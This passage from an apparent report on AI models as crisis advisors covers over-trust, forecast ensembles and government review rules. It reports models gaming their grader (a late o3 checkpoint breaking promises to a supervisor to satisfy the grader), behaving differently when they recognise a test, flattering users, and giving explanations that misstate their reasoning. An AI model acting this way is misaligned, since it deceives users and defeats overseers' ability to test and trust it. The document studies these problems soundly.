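A July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, made a similar comparison for a different audience. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* whether models learn to do the task as intended or to satisfy the grader. The two usually look the same because a good grader rewards the intended behavior.

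To separate them, the researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task but company leaders prefer honesty. They trained the other on documents that reversed the two preferences. Then they gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

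| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The versions came from a part of o3's training that did not include safety training. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what the documents said the grader wanted. In coding tests, later versions sided with the grader against users more often. These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce such behavior, but they do not show how often it occurs in any model that governments use.

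An official who asks a model for advice is usually not its grader, so a model that favors its grader will flatter the official only if training rewarded flattery. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests that training sometimes does. The study by Højmark and colleagues gives a more direct reason for caution about testing, because a model that has learned to satisfy graders may give a good answer when it recognizes a test. In one example they print, GPT-5.5 identified a conflict between a user and a grader as a test and sided with the user.

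### How much a simulated crisis can tell a real leader

Panda and Reddie object that games between AI models provide data about AI models and very little about how human leaders would behave. They are right, which is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict a nuclear war between human leaders. The objection matters less to someone deciding whether to take a model's advice, because that person needs to know how the model behaves.

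Other weaknesses in these tests matter more for judging models as advisors. Payne's models played leaders, and some prompts pushed them toward risk with the line "this opportunity may not come again". Touchent told his models that their leadership expected them to win. He presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. A real leader might not keep rewording a refused question until the model cooperated. Leaders also have human advisors, can ask follow-up questions, and can reject every option on the list. When the CSIS researchers added "None of the above" to some arms-control questions, models chose it 14 times out of 24 and each time proposed cooperation with conditions.

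Training data could plausibly make models escalate more in games than a careful advisor would. Panda and Reddie point out that the literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve at length but has much less on backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on appearing willing, and models learn from those statements. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2024, but nobody has tested it.

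The escalation rates in these tests are therefore not estimates of how often an AI advisor would recommend force to a real government. Differences within a test are better evidence, because a simulation can help compare two wordings of a prompt without giving a realistic rate for either, just as SPEEDI's maps could help compare options without giving doses. An official writing standard instructions for a staff's AI model could easily add a sentence about the language of its analysis, as Touchent did, without suspecting that it might change the advice.

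Even these comparisons may exaggerate the effect of wording. In the nuclear benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed the rate of nuclear answers by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three of the eight models. Touchent's changes of language shifted one model's result by 76 points, but in a game where launching carried no risk. The benchmark's crises are more like ones a government might face, so its smaller effect is probably the better guide to ordinary changes of wording. The benchmark's finding that models often contradict themselves is harder to dismiss, because they did so even when the wording stayed the same.

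Researchers also tested most of these models without the instructions, documents and tools that a government would add. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model set up for a particular office may behave differently, and recommend testing it separately. For GenAI.mil, that would mean testing the Pentagon's own versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on the kinds of questions its staff ask.

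## How AI advisors differ from the earlier models

During the Fukushima accident, SPEEDI calculated where a plume would go, but people had to work out for themselves whether to move the patients out of Futaba Hospital. An official can now ask ChatGPT that question and get a recommendation with a page of reasons. AI advisors differ from the earlier models in at least eight ways, most of which probably make over-trust more likely.

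| Property of AI advisors | Earlier case for comparison | Effect on over-trust | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| They answer almost any question | SPEEDI mapped plumes and doses | More | Inferred |
| They have almost no record in crises | Counts of ships lost in Atlantic convoys | More | Inferred |
| They give an argument instead of a number | The false missile counts of June 1980 | More | Measured on exam and trivia questions |
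| Nobody can list their assumptions | The program behind Report 9 | More | Inferred |
| Their answers depend on wording | The equation for an epidemic's final size | More for users who ask only once | Dependence measured, effect on trust inferred |
| They can tailor answers to the asker | One VRYAN score for the whole Politburo | More | Tailoring measured, but not in crisis advice |
| Leaders can use them without a specialist | SPEEDI maps that never reached ministers | More, but less under-use | Inferred |
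| One supplier can serve many agencies | One NORAD computer feeding several command posts | More | Inferred |

### Any question, and little record

A narrow model has obvious limits, but an AI advisor answers in the same confident style whether or not anyone has tested it on the subject. An official who has found its summaries reliable for months may also trust its advice on a naval blockade. No experiment has followed officials long enough to show this, but there is evidence that such trust would be misplaced. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, GLM and Gemini each declined to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time, but they behaved very differently in crises.

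The wartime analysts could check their advice on convoys within months. An AI advisor's record in crises is harder to build, because crises are rare and suppliers replace their models so often that the record may be out of date before it is long enough to use. VRYAN and RAND's air-base study had no record of predicting wars either, so AI advisors are no worse in this respect. They may be better, because a staff can ask an AI advisor hundreds of smaller questions and check its answers within weeks. But a good record on grain prices would be weak evidence that its advice on a blockade was sound.

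### How far people follow a machine

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the best-known experiment on machine advice in a security task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, practiced five times, and then classified ten aircraft with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described that source as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

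People switched their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate rose from 20% for people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25% for those with somewhat more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. The pattern fits that conclusion, but switching is a rough measure of over-trust because it includes people who sensibly accepted correct advice.

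They also found that people followed the human analyst more often than the AI when the source had been extensively tested, but followed the AI more often when the source was still in testing. This result may matter more for AI advisors, because nobody has tested them extensively in real crises, and people may worry less about that than they would about an analyst's inexperience.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms a human. Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people gave advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust once they see errors. An AI advisor's errors about a crisis may stay hidden for years, so leaders may never learn to be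 wary of it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those rates include rounds in which the advice was correct, which were about half of the total. When the advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested source as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Military training may explain these differences, but the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, before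 most people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make under-use the larger problem, but that figure is probably inflated. The 702 participants each completed five easy rounds and should have received AI advice in four-ninths of them, or 1,560 trials. The paper analyzes 1,592, so the total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If so, people who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

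Senior officers say their trust depends on accuracy and human control. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. On a scale from 0 to 1, their trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. It averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. The survey described new military technology in a large war, including systems for strikes and intelligence collection, so it is weaker evidence about advice to a president. It also measured stated trust rather than behavior under pressure. No precision figure exists for crisis advisors, so officers cannot use one to decide whether to trust them.

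### What an argument adds

Anyone who compared two screens could see that the missile counts of June 1980 made no sense. Bad advice is harder to spot when it is well written. The aids in the aircraft experiments gave no reasons for their advice, so those experiments cannot show how much giving reasons affects whether people follow it.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people and three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). Participants read a model's answer to an exam or trivia question, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that it was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one at least 75% of the time. People reading the models' ordinary explanations ranked the two correctly only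 about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time when they read long explanations, and 57% of the time when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

On the exam questions, participants could also choose their own answer, but they chose the model's 82% of the time. This was reasonable, because when they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. However, they were too confident in their answers. A leader who is too confident may follow the best advice available and still do harm by not looking for more evidence.

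Confident wording has a similar effect. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on answers that expressed certainty about 65% of the time. The paper also estimated the chance that someone would rely on a confident wrong answer, by multiplying people's reliance by how often each model was wrong when it sounded certain. The chance was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

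The evidence on explanations is less consistent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty, and no explanation in an experiment with about 200 people. Confidence in the final decision averaged 5.70 to 5.78 out of 7 in all three groups. The AI's certainty made more difference, with confidence rising from about 5.6 when the AI's certainty was low to 5.9 when it was high. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which reviews related work, reports that explanations can improve people's judgement if they show where the model's reasoning differs from their own. Officials therefore have more reason to be wary of a long, assured answer than of explanations in general.

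### Why an explanation may not be the reason

An AI advisor generates its answer piece by piece, using billions of calculations. If an official asks for its reasons, it uses the same process to generate a plausible continuation of the conversation, which usually resembles the way a person would justify that answer. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation describes the calculations that produced the answer.

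*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced some of these calculations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the calculation estimated the rough size of the sum while another found its last digit. When asked how it had reached the correct answer, 95, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which was not the method it had used.

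*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the same research, describes a pattern that is more worrying in an advisor. When a user suggested an answer to a hard calculation, the model could start from that answer and construct steps leading to it. An official who mentions a preferred policy might get an argument built the same way.

The program behind Report 9 was messy, but its code spelled out the calculation. Changing the line that set how many households complied with quarantine changed the projected deaths, and researchers could vary the inputs to see which mattered most. If a modeler had misdescribed the program at a press conference, anyone with the code could have caught the mistake. An AI model's explanation of its answer can also be wrong, but the model calculates that answer using billions of internal numbers, which nobody can yet read as a programmer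 reads code.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is more useful than an explanation written afterward because the answer can depend on the reasoning. However, the reasoning may still omit something important. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which models mentioned the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a study that scored 12 models on how faithfully their reasoning reflected what had influenced their answers, with scores from 39.7% to 89.9%. The scores depend partly on the test, so they do not give a general rate.

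There is also evidence that the explanations contain some real information. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason in writing mention such influences much more often than other models do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation helped a second model predict the first one's answers to similar questions. But Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all raised concerns that the written reasoning of their newest models is harder to monitor.

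Experiments can sometimes reveal what an explanation leaves out. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He set five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to "high" or "low" in every combination, so he could calculate how much each one affected the answers. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models. VRYAN's builders had to choose the weights in their model, whereas Chupilkin had to infer the language models' weights from thousands of answers, and his estimates cover only the five facts he varied.

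### One question, several answers

Chupilkin then added one sentence to the prompt: "You are tested for alignment with human values." Average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and civilian victims became the most important fact for 12 models. All 20 models became less willing, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped by about 5 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 26.8 to almost zero.

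No official would add that sentence to a real request, although someone testing the model might. Still, the result shows that a model has no fixed set of weights for an auditor to find. The equation for an epidemic's final size, by contrast, gives the same answer however anyone phrases the question.

Models also give different answers to the same wording. In the nuclear benchmark, 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came from questions on which it gave a non-nuclear answer in at least one other run. This variation is likely to reduce over-trust only among people who look for it, because someone who asked once would see a single firm recommendation.

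An AI advisor can also adapt its answer to the person asking. The Politburo reportedly received one VRYAN score each month, so members who disagreed about the danger were at least arguing over the same figure. Two ministers who consult an AI advisor separately could each get a good argument for what they already believed. Researchers have shown that models can be sycophantic, but they have not shown how much this affects crisis advice.

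Human advisors also tell leaders what they want to hear, as the KGB's London officers did in their reports to Moscow. But two of those officers told the head of their station that Moscow was wrong, and Westmoreland's intelligence officers eventually testified against him. A leader who gets agreeable advice from an AI does not need to rely on a subordinate, who might later object.

### Direct access and a shared supplier

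Unlike the ministers during the Fukushima crisis, a minister with an AI advisor on a laptop could consult it without a specialist, so under-use should be less common. But specialists also catch mistakes, as Petrov did because he knew enough about his satellites to distrust them.

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop on an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered technology and regional experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military options and predict their consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked, why it recommended what it did, and how its advice compared with that of the people in the room. A leader consulting it alone at night might ask fewer questions. The participants also worried that people would defer to the AI, and one compared having it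 at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there. The workshop collected informed opinions about an imaginary system and took no measurements.

Agreement among agencies is weaker evidence when they all use the same model. Suppose three agencies each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be right 51.2% of the time and all three wrong 0.8%, so an answer they agree on is about 98% likely to be right. If all three pass on the same model's answer, they always agree, but the answer is only 80% likely to be right. The command posts had the same problem in June 1980, when one computer supplied several screens, but they could check the sensors directly. The Pentagon's platform offers models from three companies, which helps only to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

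Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the agency that develops and owns an AI system could gain influence over other agencies, and that the Defense Department has the most money to build one. Owning the system would help the department in arguments with other agencies, whether or not the system gave better advice.

The two sides in a crisis might also use the same AI supplier. They could then misread the situation in the same way, but they might still get different recommendations. CSIS found that a model's advice can depend on which country it is advising. A shared model might help each side predict the other. There is no evidence from a real crisis about which effect would be stronger.

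### Where an AI advisor is better

An AI advisor can take in evidence that no form asks for. In Vietnam, it could have read whatever a district advisor thought worth writing down about a hamlet, including notes on its Catholic school. If he had mentioned that the hamlet chief had started sleeping elsewhere, the AI could have taken that into account without waiting for headquarters to revise the worksheet.

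An AI advisor can also generate arguments against its own recommendation. Nobody could ask VRYAN for the best case that the United States did not intend to attack. Chivvis and Kavanagh think an AI used this way could challenge leaders' assumptions and weaken groupthink. The opposing case may be persuasive even if it is wrong, since a model can write a good argument for almost anything. It is useful because it gives officials facts and alternatives to check.

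An AI advisor can also object to the question. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject every listed option, some did. Those models usually combined the options or attached conditions to them, for instance by proposing diplomacy backed by pressure.

An AI advisor can state its uncertainty in words that people understand. Steyvers and colleagues had models write versions of their explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. In cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the correct one. A leader who knows an answer is doubtful can at least wait or consult someone else. But AI advisors may not match their wording to their internal probabilities unless someone designs them to.

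Finally, a leader can question an AI advisor directly. Boris Johnson could have asked one to explain doubling times in several different ways, using his own examples, without a room full of scientists watching. This could plausibly help a prime minister, but nobody has tested whether it does.

### The same question put to an index and an AI advisor

Suppose a committee wants to know whether a rival is preparing a surprise attack and whether to put its own forces on alert. It has an index like VRYAN and an AI advisor. The results below are invented.

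The index has dropped from 46 to 41 in a month, and 40 is critical. A skeptical official asks the analysts which entries changed. Nearly all of the drop comes from a new estimate of the rival's computer industry, and with the old estimate the score returns to 46. The official can also try other weights, which could make the same country look safe or nearly defenseless. She then asks why a lead in computers would make anyone launch missiles. The index's builders assumed that link, so the index can't be used to explain it. The index also has no entry for the rival's offer last week to open talks.

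The AI advisor reads the same data, the reports from officers abroad and the offer of talks. The official's staff ask it the question 20 times, and it recommends an alert 14 times. Its explanations give a series of blood drives as the main reason, followed by a military exercise. The official could not rely on a table of weights if she asked the advisor for one, but she can have her staff remove one item at a time and run the question again.

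| Change to the request | Runs recommending an alert |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 20 |
| Leave out the reports of blood drives | 13 of 20 |
| Leave out the sentence "We must never be taken by surprise again" | 5 of 20 |

The blood drives came first in the explanations but made almost no difference to the recommendation, while a sentence about surprise that appeared in none of the explanations made a large one. The test may understate the effect of the blood drives, because the exercise alone might have been enough to produce the recommendation. She could check by removing both the exercise and the blood drives.

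She then asks the advisor for an innocent explanation of the exercise, which the index could not have provided. The advisor replies that the rival holds an exercise every November, which her staff can confirm from their own files.

The official needed the analysts' help and access to their data to challenge the index, but only an hour and the exact text of the request to challenge the AI advisor. But a committee member who receives only the finished recommendation from a colleague cannot discover the sentence about surprise.

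## Checks on a model's advice, and the evidence that they work

A committee member who sees only a finished recommendation relies on whatever checks the staff did first. The evidence that these checks work is uneven. Researchers have scored combined forecasts against real outcomes and tested human reviewers in many experiments. Auditors have examined whether British departments follow their quality rules, but not whether the rules lead to better decisions. The least tested check is a procedure for comparing rival explanations, which American intelligence advisers proposed after studying the 1983 war scare.

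### Comparing the risks of rival explanations

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board objected less to the conclusion of the 1984 American estimates, which had dismissed the Soviet fear of war, than to the way analysts had settled on one explanation and explained away evidence that did not fit. For cases where the evidence is thin and a mistake could be disastrous, it recommended a different procedure:

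1. Write out each major explanation of the evidence in full.
2. Give each one a rough probability, such as "slightly better than even".
3. Estimate the harm if leaders reject that explanation and it turns out to be true.

The Board gave three explanations for Soviet behavior in the early 1980s. Soviet leaders might have been spreading propaganda to slow American rearmament, exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle at home, or genuinely afraid of a first strike. American officials would probably not have made war more likely by wrongly believing the fear was real, but if they had wrongly dismissed it, they might have held a provocative exercise or moved forces in a way that set off Soviet warnings.

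Multiplying the probability by the harm gives a rough measure of how much attention each explanation deserves. The numbers here are invented.

| Explanation | Chance it is true | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| Power struggle | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
| Genuine fear | 15% | 100 | 15 |

Genuine fear is the least likely explanation but deserves the most attention. Propaganda would matter more only if the probability of genuine fear fell below 3%. Even leaders who doubt the fear is real can look for a precaution with few drawbacks that would help if it were. For example, they can leave American forces at their normal alert level when Soviet forces raise theirs, as American officers did during Able Archer.

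The method is easy to abuse. Anyone can make an unlikely disaster outweigh everything else by rating its harm high enough, and the KGB could have defended RYaN this way. The Board's two weights also leave out the drawbacks of the precaution. A precaution with drawbacks rated at 4 is worth taking if it halves an expected harm of 15, but if it might also frighten the other side into preparing for war, its true drawbacks are much greater than 4.

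The Board based its proposal on one episode, judged in hindsight, and did not run a trial. It also quoted a 1983 intelligence review that attributed earlier failures to an "addiction to single-outcome forecasting". The review is stronger evidence for the Board's account of what went wrong than for its proposed fix.

Leaders also have to hear the rival explanation. In June 1984 the CIA director, William Casey, sent President Reagan a memo suggesting that the Soviet Union might really be preparing for war. He argued that some of its measures caused too much discontent among consumers and troops to be bluster. Some officials on the National Intelligence Council were upset because they had concluded the opposite in their own agreed estimate a month earlier.

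An AI advisor can draft rival explanations in seconds, so this check suits it well. Officials should be more careful with the weights, because an AI's probabilities for a crisis have almost no track record, and how bad a mistake would be is a political judgement.

### Combining independent forecasts

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. More than 90 teams sent it forecasts, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, and each week the Hub combined the latest ones into a single forecast.

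*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks on how well they predicted weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead. One was a baseline that predicted deaths would stay at the latest week's level. The scores accounted for each forecast's range as well as its central estimate.

| Forecast | Error compared with the baseline | How often its 95% range held the true number |
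|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model | 0.63 | 93% |
| IHME's transmission model | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Worst model | 3.17 | 87% |

The combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline but was only slightly better than the best single model. Its main advantage was that officials did not have to guess which team would do best. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline. The combined forecast was rarely the best for a particular state and week, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time.

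The combined forecast did worst when officials most needed it. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Forecasts of reported cases were even less reliable. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of 95% ranges containing the true number fell below half during the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron surges. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, the true number fell outside the combined forecast's range in most places, even one week ahead.

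Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that they differ. If $n$ models each have a typical error $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two models' errors is $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging ten models with independent errors reduces the typical error to about 32% of one model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the figure is 80%, and adding more models can never bring it below 77%. Forecasters at the start of a surge all have much the same recent data, and none knows how people will react, so their errors probably become more correlated then.

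### Whether a second AI is an independent check

An official who distrusts one AI advisor can easily ask another, but the advisors' agreement is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined errors made by more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, with more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

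Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but models from different companies also shared them. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across different companies and designs. If that pattern continues, AI models will become less useful as checks on each other as they become more accurate.

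Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and random, an answer they share is about 98% likely to be right. But suppose that when one is wrong, the other is wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A shared answer is then about 92% likely to be right, so the chance that it is wrong rises from about 2% to 8%.

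Some of the overlap may come from exam questions that have one especially tempting wrong answer, and results on exams may not carry over to crises. But a crisis can also have a tempting wrong answer, and two models trained on similar texts may both give it. Nobody has measured how often this happens in crises.

Using one AI to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked wrong answers as correct when those answers matched their own. They often overrated models from their own company even more.

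Disagreement between two AIs is still useful, because an official can learn from it that at least one of them is wrong. When they agree, the official still needs to check their answer against a different kind of evidence, as missile-warning officers did when they compared a computer's count with radar data. For an AI advisor, that evidence could be the original field reports or the judgment of an expert who has not yet seen the AI's answer. Staff could also test several models on past questions with known answers and pair the ones whose mistakes overlap least.

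### Quality rules for government models

The British government's rulebook for analysis, the AQuA Book, grew out of a failed competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. The companies that run British rail franchises have little money of their own, so the Department for Transport could require their parent companies to commit a loan in case the operator ran into trouble. The department told bidders it would use a model to calculate how large a loan was needed to keep the risk of default below a set limit. It announced a winner in August 2012 and canceled the competition in October.

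Officials had made mistakes in the calculation, such as leaving out inflation, according to the UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*. Correct arithmetic would not have been enough, because officials had also ignored the published method. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) found that in June a committee of senior officials had instead set the loans according to its own view of what was appropriate, and had treated the bidders inconsistently.

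The department's outside lawyers raised a concern within days, and officials had seven weeks before the announcement to report the problem to their superiors. Instead, the minister received inaccurate accounts of how the committee had set the loans. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* concluded that none of the department's lines of defense had worked. Out-Law News reported that refunding the four bidders' expenses was expected to cost about £40 million.

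The Treasury then reviewed models across government, and a working group published the first AQuA Book in 2015. The Government Analysis Function published the current edition in July 2025. Its firmest rule is that the person who checks an analysis must be independent of the person who did it. Analysts should also keep a log of their assumptions and who approved them, and the amount of checking should match the risk. The new edition also covers AI models. Because their workings are hard to inspect, it relies more on expert checks of the outputs and regular tests for unexpected behavior.

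Departments have only partly followed the rules. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 models that departments considered critical to their work, and found no single body responsible for the models' standards. In its case studies, the analyst who checked a model usually belonged to the same team as the one who built it. Departments had approved some models that did not meet their own standards, and they generally presented results as single best estimates.

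The auditors also found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two of one department's models. Nobody had independently verified either model, and the department corrected the errors before it published its accounts. This is good evidence that an outside check can catch large mistakes, but it does not show how much the AQuA Book helps, because the audit did not compare decisions made with and without it.

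Outsiders could check little for themselves. The auditors found no public information on 45 of the 75 models they sampled, and departments had not published any of the models themselves. Since then, the UK government's *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023) has told departments to publish an annual list of their critical models. The Ministry of Defence publishes one, but the current rules let departments leave out models for national security reasons. Models for use in a military crisis may therefore get the least outside scrutiny.

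The rule about independent checkers applies directly to AI advisors, but an assumptions log won't work because nobody can list an AI model's assumptions. A department could instead record the exact request, the model version and every answer, and keep a set of test questions to repeat whenever the supplier changes the model. Rewording a request to see whether the answer changes is roughly equivalent to the sensitivity tests in the operations researchers' 1971 guidelines.

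### People who approve a machine's answer

Governments often promise that a person will have to approve any recommendation a machine makes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. Wrong suggestions sharply reduced the accuracy of the radiologists described earlier, even though they had years of experience.

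*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A reviewer therefore needs some knowledge or skill that the model lacks, which requiring a signature does not ensure.

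A weak reviewer can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose a model gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of the wrong answers but also overturns 5% of the 900 correct ones, which is 45. The final list has 105 errors, five more than before the review.

Some designs do better than a simple request for approval. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion about replacing an ingredient in a meal. Some participants had to give their own answer first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations from the AI did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so busy staff might soon stop using them.

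Writing down a judgement before seeing the model's advice also leaves a record of whether the advice changed anyone's mind. The method reduces over-trust but does not eliminate it. Participants in the aircraft experiments answered first and still accepted some wrong advice. Answering first can also make people defend a bad first guess, and it may increase under-use of the model.

The officials who approved the rail franchise had an inaccurate account of how the committee had set the loans, so thinking harder would not have been enough. Someone who reviews an AI advisor's recommendation should therefore see the original request and all the answers. Reviewers would probably also do better with a specific task, such as checking three factual claims against the files, than with a general request to approve.

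An organization can test its reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Britain's energy department trains staff on a sabotaged model, according to the Government Analysis Function. A crisis staff could mix 20 flawed AI recommendations into a drill. It would have to keep those recommendations well away from real decisions, because NORAD's false alarm in November 1979 began with test data on a live screen.

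### When a decision is due in minutes

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board estimated that Soviet leaders would have had perhaps ten minutes to respond after confirming an attack. In that time they would have had to confer, agree and give orders, probably while moving to a bunker. Few checks can be done in ten minutes unless someone has prepared them in advance. The times in this table are rough estimates.

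| Check | Preparation | Time needed in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing rival explanations | Days to write them and agree on precautions | A few minutes to update the probabilities |
| Combining models | Months to collect models and score them | A few minutes, if all are already running |
| Asking a second AI | Days to learn where its mistakes overlap with the first one's | About a minute |
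| Independent review under the AQuA Book | None | Days or weeks |
| Recording one's own judgement first | A short drill | Seconds |
| Looking at a separate source of evidence | Years, if it requires new sensors | Seconds |

An official with only minutes left can still write down a judgement before reading the AI's answer, and look at one source the AI did not use. Comparing rival explanations can also work if the staff have already agreed on a precaution to take when they cannot rule out an unlikely but dangerous explanation. Leaders should be able to reverse the precaution, and it should not alarm the other side.

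A second AI can answer quickly enough to be consulted in a crisis, but its agreement is weak evidence that the first model's advice is right, and a hurried official may give it too much weight. A full independent review has to take place before the crisis and cover the version of the model and the standing instructions that staff will use during it.

For most decisions in the earlier cases, officials had more than ten minutes. At Fukushima they had hours, and British ministers in 2020 had weeks. More time helps only if someone uses it, and in the rail competition seven weeks were wasted.

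The AQuA Book accepts that the need for an urgent analysis may outweigh the risk of poor quality. When time is short, it tells analysts to check the riskiest parts first and to state what they have not checked. An official passing on an AI's advice could likewise state the missing checks in one sentence, such as "We asked one model once, and nobody has compared its answer with the field reports."
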